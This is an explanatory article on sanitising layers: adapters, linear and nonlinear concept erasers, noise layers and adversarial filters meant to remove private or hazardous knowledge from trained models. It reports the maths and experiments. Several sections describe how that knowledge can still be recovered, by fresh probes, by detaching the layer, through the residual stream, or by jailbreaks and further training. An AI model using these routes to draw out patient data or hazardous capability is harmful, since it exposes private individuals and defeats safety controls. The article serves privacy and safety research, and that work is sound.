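# Sanitising layers: added layers trained to remove sensitive knowledge from an existing AI model

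## What a sanitising layer is and what it is meant to do

A sanitising layer is a small component that engineers add inside an already trained AI model so that certain knowledge no longer reaches the model's output. They train only the new component and normally leave the original weights, the numbers the model acquired in training, unchanged. The name covers several methods, which researchers have published as unlearning layers, unlearning adapters, representation transformations and concept erasers. Most of the work belongs to machine unlearning, a field in which researchers try to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain data.

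A hospital might buy a model for drafting clinical notes that the vendor has fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of data) on old discharge summaries that still contain names. A clinician writing up one patient could then accept an autocomplete suggestion that puts another patient's name, appointment and phone number in the note. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario of this kind, and another in which patients withdraw consent after training has finished. The hospital can delete those patients' files, but the files have already affected the model's weights.

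These scenarios are invented, but models do reproduce patient data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models for diagnosis on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models got better at diagnosis but also reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information from those records. The researchers read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 cases of possibly sensitive detail, such as family relationships, that the standard definition of protected health information doesn't cover.

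Other medical models leak far less. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a small model on the coded hospital histories of 228,508 patients. They prompted it with just enough of a history to single out one patient, and counted how often it then produced a depression diagnosis. It did so no more often for patients in the training data than for patients outside it. In a second test, they gave every patient a random label, A or B. The model recovered the labels with a score of 0.549, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model deliberately overfitted to only 1,000 patients recovered them almost perfectly. So the hospital should measure how much its model leaks before it repairs anything, and it should probably worry most about a model trained repeatedly on a small set of records.

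### Why add a layer instead of retraining

The clean remedy is to train the model again without the records. The forget set holds the examples the model should lose, and the retain set holds the examples it should keep. The retrained model is what the original training procedure would produce from the retain set alone, and the whole field uses it as the standard for judging removal. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) credits the computer scientists Cao and Yang with the strict version of this standard, under which removal succeeds if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as a retrained one.

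The usual reason for not retraining is the time and computing it takes. Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, added "unlearning layers" to T5, a family of language models. When the three-billion-parameter version had to forget 0.5% of the data for a film-review task, retraining took about seven and a half hours and training the layer took a little over two and a half. The saving was proportionally much smaller on a conversation-summarising task, where retraining took roughly 23 hours and training the layer took 17. Retraining in these tests meant repeating the fine-tuning on a modest dataset. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call repeating a large language model's full training run generally infeasible. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, report a much larger speed-up than in the T5 tests,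 233-fold over retraining on their largest image dataset.

The hospital may also lack the data, because it bought the model and the vendor's training set may be confidential. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues use the example of a financial question-answering model trained on documents with clients' account details. They say that storage, privacy or access limits often rule out a complete retain set, so they build a substitute from texts that resemble the forget set and from general text. Almudévar and Ortega offer a variant that needs no retained examples, only the forget set and counts of the examples in each class. Sometimes the forget set is missing because someone has properly deleted it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) addresses that case with auxiliary information saved during the original training.

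The adapter that Wang and colleagues designed is also reversible, since removing it restores the original computation exactly. It starts out as the identity, passing its input through unchanged, so inserting it has no effect until training begins. A bank could attach such a layer in one product and leave it off in another, or remove it if it damaged unrelated answers.

Much of the pressure to remove sensitive knowledge from models comes from data protection law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) holds that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous. According to a law firm's summary, CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, regulators who find that a developer broke data protection rules in building a model might order it to erase data or retrain the model. A sanitising layer leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so adding one would not satisfy an order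 to retrain.

For large language models, comparison with a retrained model is mostly theoretical because nobody has the retrained model. Many researchers instead show that the model no longer reveals the targeted content in their tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that a developer without a retrained reference should either justify a substitute or describe the aim differently, for example as non-disclosure. By that standard, many sanitising layers are non-disclosure tools. The retrained model is also an imperfect standard of privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, any mechanism meeting a definition that perfect retraining also meets lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct nearly all the training data, exposing people who never asked for deletion.

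### Where the layer sits

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes that list through many stages of arithmetic. The list at any given stage is an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. Each block has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward network then processes each token's activation separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to a running sum, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a block computes

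$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{FFN}(x),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream and FFN the feed-forward network. After the last block a final classifier converts $x$ into a score for every possible next token. In an image model the corresponding step gives a score for every class of image.

An adapter is a small trainable module that engineers add to a model whose existing weights are frozen, meaning held constant during training. The most common kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. The inner dimension of that product is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 64 have about 524,000 between them. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified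 Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses rank-64 adapters on the attention matrices of a model's last 16 layers. After training, an engineer can store $W + BA$ as the new $W$, so that the adapter is no longer a separate part and the method becomes an ordinary change to the weights.

A sanitising layer can sit on the whole residual stream, between two blocks, so that everything later in the model works from filtered activations. But the later blocks' own weights also hold knowledge. If the feed-forward network in block 20 stores a fact about a patient, a sanitising layer after block 10 cannot delete it. At best, the layer can remove the cue, such as the patient's name, that would have triggered its recall.

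Wang and colleagues place an adapter on the output of the feed-forward network in each of several chosen blocks. They chose this position because earlier studies had found that feed-forward networks play a key role in storing facts. The second step of each chosen block becomes $x \leftarrow x + U\,\mathrm{FFN}(x)$, where $U$ is the adapter's matrix. This narrow edit should limit damage to the model's other abilities, but it does not filter what the residual stream already contained.

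Almudévar and Ortega put their layer just before the final classifier. It replaces the last activation $z$ with $f(z)$, where $f$ is a linear map or a very small network. Such a layer takes little compute to train, and almost nothing after it could bring the information back. However, all earlier activations remain unsanitised. Their experiments are on image classifiers, and they leave language models to future work.

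### Records, attributes and fields of knowledge

"Specified knowledge" covers at least three different things, and the yardstick of the retrained model fits only the first of them well.

The hospital's problem concerns individual records. *REMEDI* (2026), a benchmark built on patient records, has a typical set-up in which the forget set is a list of patients and the diseases the model predicts stay the same. The model should still recognise diabetes but lose what it learned from the diabetic patients on the list. Here the retrained model is well defined, at least in principle. Requests to forget everything about one person are harder. Qiu and colleagues report that researchers usually handle them by collecting examples about the person and using those as the forget set.

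A designer may also want to remove a personal attribute. For example, an employer might want a model's activations for a job application to contain no information about the applicant's gender. No particular group of training examples taught the model about gender, so there is no obvious set to leave out when retraining. The designer instead uses examples labelled with the attribute and tries to make the label impossible to predict from the activations. Almudévar and Ortega distinguish this work, known as concept erasure, from their own, which aims to remove the influence of whole examples or classes.

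The third target is a field of hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The forget set is only a sample of the field, so the layer has to generalise to documents nobody collected. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is much harder than deleting data, because a model may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless facts it kept. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning. Even retraining the model without the collected documents might not remove the knowledge, since the model could still work out their content from everything else.

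In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that a language model used in a high-stakes setting should contain only the knowledge its task requires. Fine-tuning, he reasoned, rewards or penalises outward behaviour but leaves most of the underlying mechanism in place. That would explain why jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) kept working and why a handful of further training examples could undo that training. If a model lacks a capability, it cannot misuse it, even in ways no one predicted. Casper distinguished passive scoping, where the model keeps only what is on an approved list, from active scoping, where developers remove specific items. Sanitising layers are mostly an attempt at active scoping.

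Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish more sharply between alignment and capability control. They define alignment as making a model follow human intentions and values, which depends on context, so a chemistry question may be fine in a classroom and alarming elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control sets hard limits that hold in every context, including under deliberate attack, and they argue that developers should pursue it as a separate goal. In support, they conjecture that most of the performance loss blamed on alignment really comes from restricting capabilities. Even without that conjecture, the distinction is useful because it gives a demanding test for a sanitising layer, which a layer that only makes a model less inclined to discuss pathogens does not meet.

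### What an outsider can reach

How demanding the test is in practice depends on what the outsider has access to.

With text output only, the outsider types prompts and reads replies. "Sanitised" then has to mean that no prompt brings out the knowledge, even one written by someone trying hard to get it. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that repeated or adaptive querying may get round output filters, and attackers can try the same methods on a sanitising layer. Some services also return the probability of each token, which helps an attacker with membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data).

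An outsider may instead receive the activations that come out of the layer, as when an organisation runs part of a model itself and sends the activations to a partner. Keeping sensitive information out of the model's text is then not enough, because the activations may still contain it. The usual test uses a probe, a separate classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. For gender, "sanitised" means that no probe does better than a guess based on how common each gender is. For a deleted patient record, the fair comparison is with the activations of a model retrained without the record, which would still reflect general medical patterns. Casper's 2023 proposal included a test of this sort for hazardous knowledge, in which it would be a bad sign if a probe could predict whether a described route to a bioweapon would work.

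An outsider with the full weights can do all of this and can also detach the layer, read the activations in front of it, or train the model further. Against such an outsider, "sanitised" would have to mean that nobody can recover the knowledge from the files. A separate layer on a frozen base model cannot meet that standard if the base model already held the knowledge. Qiu and colleagues list this as a weakness of added structures, because switching them off can bring the content back. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge the limitation and claim protection only for access through a service. Wang and colleagues criticise prompts and filters for leaving the underlying model unchanged, but their own adapter does the same.

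Siddiqui and colleagues call the two outcomes suppression, which stops knowledge from affecting the output, and removal, which makes it unrecoverable even by someone who holds the weights. For the hospital, suppression may be enough while the model stays on its own servers and staff see only finished text, but it is no longer enough once the hospital shares the model files. Merging a LoRA adapter into the weights leaves no separate part for an outsider to remove, but anyone with a copy of the original model still has the knowledge, and further training may restore it in the merged model. Almudévar and Ortega suggest using their training objective to change the whole network in front of the classifier instead of adding a layer. They expect this to erase the information from the weights themselves but to require much more computing.

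## Mathematical results on what an added layer can remove

A sanitising layer can delete information about an input so completely that no later part of the model can recover it from the activation. This follows from the data-processing inequality. The theorem does not cover facts that the model can get from places the layer does not filter.

### What later steps cannot recover

Suppose a model reads job applications. Let $Z$ be the applicant's gender and $X$ the activation at some layer. The entropy $H(Z)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about $Z$ before seeing anything. It is one bit if women and men apply equally often. $H(Z\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once they have seen the activation. Mutual information is the difference:

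$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid X).$$

If the activation determines the applicant's gender, the mutual information is one bit. It is zero exactly when $X$ and $Z$ are statistically independent. In that case, no probe can predict gender better than guessing from the base rates, however much data and computing power it uses.

Now add a layer that replaces $X$ with $r(X)$, and let $Y$ be whatever the rest of the model produces from $r(X)$. The data-processing inequality is

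$$I(Y;Z) \le I(r(X);Z) \le I(X;Z).$$

Someone who has $r(X)$ can run the rest of the model to get $Y$, so seeing $Y$ gives them no information about $Z$ that they could not already work out. If the layer reduces the middle term to zero, no one can learn anything about the applicant's gender from the output. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, use the inequality to justify editing a model's activations rather than its weights, and Almudévar and Ortega train their layer on an objective based on mutual information.

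Many layers, however, delete nothing. If $r$ is invertible, then $r(X)$ holds exactly as much information as $X$. Shrinking a coordinate to a thousandth of its size, for example, removes no information, because multiplying by a thousand restores it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) analyses a soft filter that shrinks some coordinates without deleting any, and shows that a linear probe can compensate by changing its weights. The same problem probably affects many trained adapters. Wang and colleagues' adapter starts as the identity matrix, and a square matrix usually stays invertible during training unless something forces it to lose rank. Such a layer can still change what the model writes, because the frozen blocks after it cannot adjust to the change. But this only suppresses the knowledge, since a new probe can learn to compensate for the layer.

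Ordinary transformer layers don't delete the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts always produce different activations (also called hidden states). *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that this result depends on conditions, all of which the language model GPT-2 meets. In GPT-2, the last layer's activations, taken over all the tokens, determine the prompt uniquely, and an attacker's only difficulty is computing it. So a designer cannot assume that the model has discarded a name or a diagnosis by the time the activation reaches the sanitising layer.

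### Two routes around the layer

In the inequality, $Z$ varies between inputs, as gender does between applicants, whereas a fact stored in the weights of later blocks stays the same. The output is $Y = g_\theta(r(X))$, where $\theta$ stands for those weights. The inequality limits what $Y$ reveals about the input, but not what it reveals about $\theta$. If a later block has memorised a patient's diagnosis, the patient's name is enough of a cue for the model to output it.

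To close this route, the layer has to remove the cue by making the activation the same whether or not the prompt refers to that patient. This is hard for the hospital because its software needs names to write notes, and a date of birth or an unusual combination of illnesses might serve as a cue just as well. To remove hazardous knowledge about pathogens, the layer would have to remove any sign that a question concerns pathogens, and the model would then lose harmless microbiology too.

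The other route is the residual stream, which bypasses an adapter like Wang and colleagues'. Even if that adapter deleted the feed-forward network's entire output ($U = 0$), the stream would keep all the information about $Z$ it already contained.

Some of that information enters before the first block, through the embedding, which is the list of numbers the model looks up for each token. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reports that embeddings also encode knowledge about concepts, and that erasure methods centred on feed-forward networks overlook it. A layer that acts on the whole residual stream does cover this information, but it has to act at every token position. Otherwise, attention in a later block could retrieve the information from a position the layer left unchanged.

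### Erasing a concept from linear probes

Full independence between activation and concept is difficult to achieve, but a weaker goal has an exact solution. A linear probe predicts $Z$ from a weighted sum of the activation's components plus a constant. Belrose and colleagues say that an activation "linearly guards" a concept if no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which ignores the activation entirely. This has to hold for every convex loss, a class that includes the losses people normally use to train such probes. They prove that an activation linearly guards a concept if and only if every component of the activation has zero covariance with the concept:

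$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z) = \mathbb{E}[X_i Z] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\,\mathbb{E}[Z] = 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

For a label that is 0 or 1, the covariance equals $P(Z=1)\,(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, so it is zero exactly when both groups have the same average activation. In that case, a linear probe with a convex loss can do no better than giving every example the same prediction. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss on a group is at least the loss from giving every example in the group the group's average prediction. Because the probe is linear, that average prediction is also its prediction for the group's average activation, which is the same for both groups. If the averages differ, a probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than the constant prediction by varying its predictions slightly along the difference between the averages.

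Many edits achieve zero covariance, including replacing every activation with zeros. Belrose and colleagues look for the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) with the smallest mean squared change to the activation. They call the solution LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = \big(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\big)^{+}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the activation, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is its covariance with the concept, and $^{+}$ marks a pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. $W$ rescales the activation so that it varies equally in all directions. $P$ then picks out the part that lies along the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result. With one binary concept and an invertible $\Sigma_{XX}$, writing $c$ for $\Sigma_{XZ}$, this simplifies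 to

$$r(x) = x - c\;\frac{c^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{c^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}c}.$$

A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let $n$ be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$x = z\,(1,0) + n\,(1,1), \qquad \text{so } x_1 = z + n \text{ and } x_2 = n.$$

Then

$$c = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{XX}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

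The fraction in the formula equals $x_1 - x_2$, so the eraser maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$. It subtracts $x_1 - x_2 = z$, the concept, from the first coordinate, and the mean squared change is 1. The simpler method of replacing $x_1$ with 0 also removes $z$, but it discards the $n$ that $x_1$ contained, and the mean squared change is $\mathbb{E}[(z+n)^2] = 2$. The eraser makes a smaller change because it uses the second coordinate to separate $n$ from $z$ in the first.

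The method takes little compute to fit and can leave other information mostly intact. Belrose and colleagues applied it to representations of short biographies from BERT, an early language model. Linear probes could then predict the person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What a linear eraser leaves behind

In the two-dimensional example the eraser removes $z$ completely, since only $n$ is left. This does not hold in general. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the concept be their product, $z = x_1 x_2$. Then

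$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, z) = \mathbb{E}[x_1^2 x_2] = \mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0,$$

and the same holds for $x_2$. The activation already guards the concept against every linear probe, so the eraser subtracts nothing. Yet anyone who multiplies the two coordinates reads the concept without error. The mutual information is one full bit both before and after the edit.

The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so they can do that multiplication. A feed-forward network could compute $x_1 x_2$ and write the result into the residual stream, where a linear probe could read it. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits the total information but not how much of it linear probes can use. A linear eraser at a single layer may therefore have only a temporary effect.

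Belrose and colleagues respond by erasing at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser at the input of the first block, pass the edited activations through that block, fit the next eraser on the results, and repeat this through the last layer. They tested it by erasing information about each word's part of speech. In the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the average error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions at every layer left it at 0.69. The damage therefore came from losing the part-of-speech information, which suggests that scrubbing will make text prediction worse whenever the model relies on the erased concept for its ordinary work.

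Real activations often contain a lot of nonlinear information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity photographs. It measured leakage with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random person who has an attribute above a random person who lacks it, so 0.5 is guessing. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new photographs, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554 and small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. The theorem guarantees that linear probes score 0.5 on the fitting data, so that result is no evidence of privacy.

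He and colleagues also prove that linear erasure conflicts with usefulness whenever the concept is statistically associated with the task. In their main example, a hospital shares chest X-ray activations so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. In their data, about 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. A linear score that averaged 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the rest, with or without a tube, would therefore average 0.88 in the tube group and 0.11 in the other group. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal. The score must then either lose its signal or treat patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube, which leaks information about the tube.

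Both effects appeared in their experiment. After erasure, the AUROC of a linear detector of collapsed lungs, the permitted task, fell from 0.907 to 0.731. An attacker who knew each patient's diagnosis could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771. A small neural network's score on the permitted task fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so the eraser mostly reduced performance for recipients using simple tools. He and colleagues then changed the target and removed only the linear information about the tube within each diagnosis group. The linear detector recovered to 0.865, and the attacker scored about the same as before, 0.767. This version deliberately keeps whatever the diagnosis implies about the tube.

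Even if what is released is completely independent of the sensitive fact, it may not protect someone whose attacker has other information. For example, if two independent fair coin flips determine the diagnosis and the tube, and only whether they match is released, then the release is independent of the tube. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the release to work out the tube.

### The price of erasing against every probe

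To stop nonlinear probes as well, the layer has to make $I(r(X);Z)$ zero. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on how much of the original activation can survive this. The layer sees only $X$, so $I(r(X);X)$ equals $I(r(X);Z) + I(r(X);X\mid Z)$. Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, which leaves

$$I(r(X);X) = I(r(X);X\mid Z) \le H(X\mid Z).$$

Suppose the activation $X$ takes four equally likely values, $a$ and $b$ for women and $c$ and $d$ for men, so it holds two bits. A layer that maps $a$ and $c$ to one output, and $b$ and $d$ to another, hides gender completely and keeps one bit, the maximum under the bound. In general, hiding an attribute $Z$ completely loses at least $H(X) - H(X\mid Z)$, which is the mutual information $I(X;Z)$. For a two-valued attribute, this is at most one bit.

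A layer is known to reach the one-bit bound only under strong conditions: the activation takes finitely many values, the designer knows how those values are distributed in each group, and each group's probabilities are a rearrangement of the other's. If the probabilities don't match in this way, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information. One bit may seem a small loss from a list of several hundred numbers, but the bound counts all bits equally. When the concept and the task overlap, as chest tubes and collapsed lungs do, the lost bit may be one that the task needs.

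In practice, erasure has been much more damaging. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that strong erasure often requires neutralising a large part of the activation space, which may make the remainder less useful. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that earlier methods did not fully erase the concept. On three datasets, the best earlier method left a nonlinear probe 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on BERT models fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points above on the unmodified model. The earlier methods included training against an adversary, a second network that tries to read the concept.

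Akbari and colleagues developed Obliviator, which transforms the activation in many small steps. Each step reduces a statistic that, with suitable settings, is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent. Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to roughly chance, so they could measure how much useful information is lost when a concept is fully erased. The loss was smaller for more capable language models. On activations from DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model, with profession labels available during erasure, hiding gender reduced profession accuracy only mildly. They infer that much of the loss comes from how a particular model mixes gender with profession in its activations, and not necessarily from a link between the two in the world. The loss grew when they skewed the erasure data so that one group supplied most of the examples of each class.

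Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, further reduced the loss of other information. They train an encoder to produce an erased activation and a decoder to rebuild the original from the erased activation and the concept label. Accurate reconstruction shows that little besides the concept was lost, and a penalty pushes the erased activation towards independence from the concept. The table compares their results with Obliviator's on the biographies at similar levels of gender leakage. Guessing gender would score roughly 56% or slightly less.

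| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | about 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

If Belrose and colleagues' figure of 79.3% for unedited BERT activations is comparable, nonlinear erasure now lowers profession accuracy on that model by about five points, compared with two for linear erasure. The LLaMA result is better for profession, but gender can still be predicted noticeably better than chance.

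Simai and colleagues also prove that perfect reconstruction together with perfect independence would reach the bound $H(X\mid Z)$. The proof assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept, which is not true of the chest tubes. Ordinary training on a finite dataset doesn't guarantee perfect reconstruction or perfect independence. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that nobody can feasibly hide a concept from all nonlinear probes without damaging the activation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case the activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and they suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. The recent results give less practical reason for pessimism about attributes like gender, but they don't refute the conjecture, since a stronger probe than those tested might still find the concept.

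### Adding noise instead

All these erasers need labelled examples of the concept, but differential privacy does not. It is a standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's record. Monir, Fauzan and colleagues (2026) apply it in *An Adaptive Technique for Neural Network Training with Private Features* by adding random noise at what they call a "sanitization layer". They train the whole network with this layer built in, rather than adding it to a frozen model.

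Let $A$ be a randomised procedure, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D_1)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_2)\in S] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, one person's record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Monir and colleagues usually set $\delta$ at one in 100,000.

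Their layer clips each of its $n$ numbers to a limit $C$ so that, by their calculation, a single record can change the layer's output by at most $C\sqrt{n}$. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C\sqrt{n}$, where a larger $\sigma$ gives more privacy. Lowering the limit reduces the noise needed but distorts the signal more. In their illustration, a limit of 1 turns the values 2.8, 0.9 and 1.5 into 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. A limit of 5 leaves the values unchanged but raises the noise to 2.5. A wider layer carries more features but needs more noise on each, and their simpler network was most accurate with 40 to 60 numbers in the layer.

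Differential privacy has a counterpart to the data-processing inequality. Any further computation on the noisy values keeps the guarantee, provided it does not use the private data again, so the guarantee covers the layers after the noise. Monir and colleagues treat all the trained weights as safe to disclose, but this is more doubtful for the layers before the noise. Training updates each layer using that layer's input, and the inputs to these earlier layers do not yet have noise added.

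The guarantee protects the records' input features, such as a patient's genetic profile, but not their labels, such as treatment outcomes, which Monir and colleagues assume are public. A noise layer added to the hospital's frozen model could limit what the activations reveal about the patient whose file the model is reading. The guarantee would not cover patients whose data the model had already memorised, because the weights are the same in both cases the definition compares. Differential privacy also does not hide what many records have in common, so a method for making a pathogen more dangerous could survive it if the method appears in hundreds of documents.

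The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. With $\varepsilon$ at about 1, Monir and colleagues' simpler network reached 98% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 60% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The standard method, which adds noise to the training updates, reached 80% and 45% at the same privacy level. ResNet-18, a larger network, reached 79% on CIFAR-10, but with $\varepsilon = 4.46$, at which one record can make a result about 86 times as likely. Monir and colleagues give no results for the same networks without noise, but ResNet-18 normally exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10. Stopping the training early improved the trade-off somewhat. After 30 rounds, ResNet-18 had 76.8% accuracy with $\varepsilon = 2.34$, at which one record can make a result about 10 times as likely.

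## Probing experiments on filtered activations

Before the recent nonlinear erasers, researchers mostly used adversarial filtering to hide an attribute from nonlinear probes. They trained a filter alongside an adversary, a second network that learns to predict the attribute from the filter's output. By the end of training, the adversary usually predicts no better than chance, but a new probe trained on the finished filter's output can often still predict the attribute.

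### Training a filter against an adversary

Suppose a filter should keep what a biography reveals about someone's profession and hide their gender. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the profession and $z$ the gender. Training involves the filter $f$, a classifier $c$ that predicts $y$ from $f(x)$, and the adversary $a$, which predicts $z$ from $f(x)$. Each round has three steps:

1. The filter computes $f(x)$ for a batch of examples, and the other two networks make their predictions from it.
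2. The classifier and the adversary each adjust their weights to reduce their own errors.
3. The filter adjusts its weights to reduce the classifier's error and increase the adversary's.

With $L$ for the size of an error, the objective is

$$\min_{f,\,c}\;\max_{a}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(c(f(x)),\,y)\;-\;\lambda\,L(a(f(x)),\,z)\,\big].$$

The adversary maximises this expression by making its own error small, and the filter minimises it partly by making that error large. The weight given to hiding gender, relative to predicting the profession, is $\lambda$.

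In practice, engineers usually run all three steps at once with gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky published in 2015. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight affects the error. These are passed backwards from the output to the earlier layers. A gradient reversal layer sits between the filter and the adversary. It leaves the filter's output unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass. Because this reverses the gradient's sign, the same training signal makes the adversary better at predicting gender and the filter better at hiding it.

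The filter can do well on this objective by making the adversary's predictions wrong, even if its output still reveals gender. In an extreme case, the filter could output $+1$ for women and $-1$ for men, and swap the two whenever the adversary had learned the mapping. The adversary might then be right half the time over the whole of training, although gender could be read perfectly from the output at every moment.

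The fresh-probe test avoids this problem. The researcher freezes the filter so that it can no longer adapt to the probe, then trains a new probe on the filter's outputs. If the new probe predicts the attribute better than chance on examples it wasn't trained on, the outputs still contain information about the attribute.

### What fresh probes recovered

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. They trained a small network to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while hiding the author's race, gender or age. They balanced the data so that random guessing would score 50% on each attribute. They trained the whole text-reading network as the filter, rather than adding a layer to a frozen model.

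During training, the adversary's accuracy stayed around 50%, but a fresh probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, did better in all four experiments. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy on the sentiment task (64.5% without filtering) and 63.1% on the mention task (71.5%), gender with 58.5% (60.1%) and age with 57.3% (59.4%). Counting only accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, filtering removed roughly 60% of the readable signal for race on the sentiment task and 40% on the mention task, but only around a fifth for gender and age.

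Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Larger adversaries helped in some experiments but not in others. Five adversaries together reduced the race score on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. Race was easier to recover when it was correlated with sentiment in the training data, as attributes and tasks often are in practice. In that case, a fresh probe scored 60.6% on a network trained with a single adversary.

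A year later, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues questioned how much these scores mean. They found that the fresh probe for the mention task generalised poorly to new tweets and to other kinds of text, which suggests that it had learned quirks of one dataset. Elazar and Goldberg had obtained 59.7% for race on 166,000 tweets not used to train the filter, but for the sentiment task. The leak may therefore be less useful to a real attacker than the original scores imply, at least for some attributes.

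In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) found larger leaks across seven datasets of medical records, images and text. They applied adversarial filtering while training each model, then trained a new probe on the activations of its last hidden layer. In the table, "before" means without filtering, and all figures are percentages.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Task accuracy, before → after | Attribute accuracy, before → after | Guessing the attribute |
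|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mortality index | Age band | 84.3 → 80.2 | 32.5 → 32.0 | 16.0 |
| Gender from a face | Race | 90.4 → 90.2 | 62.2 → 53.3 | 42.5 |
| Gender from a face (second dataset) | Identity | 98.8 → 97.9 | 33.7 → 30.2 | 1.4 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 91.4 → 90.8 | 31.0 → 12.6 | 1.4 |
| Age of a tweet's author | Author | 76.2 → 58.0 | 38.5 → 34.3 | 6.9 |
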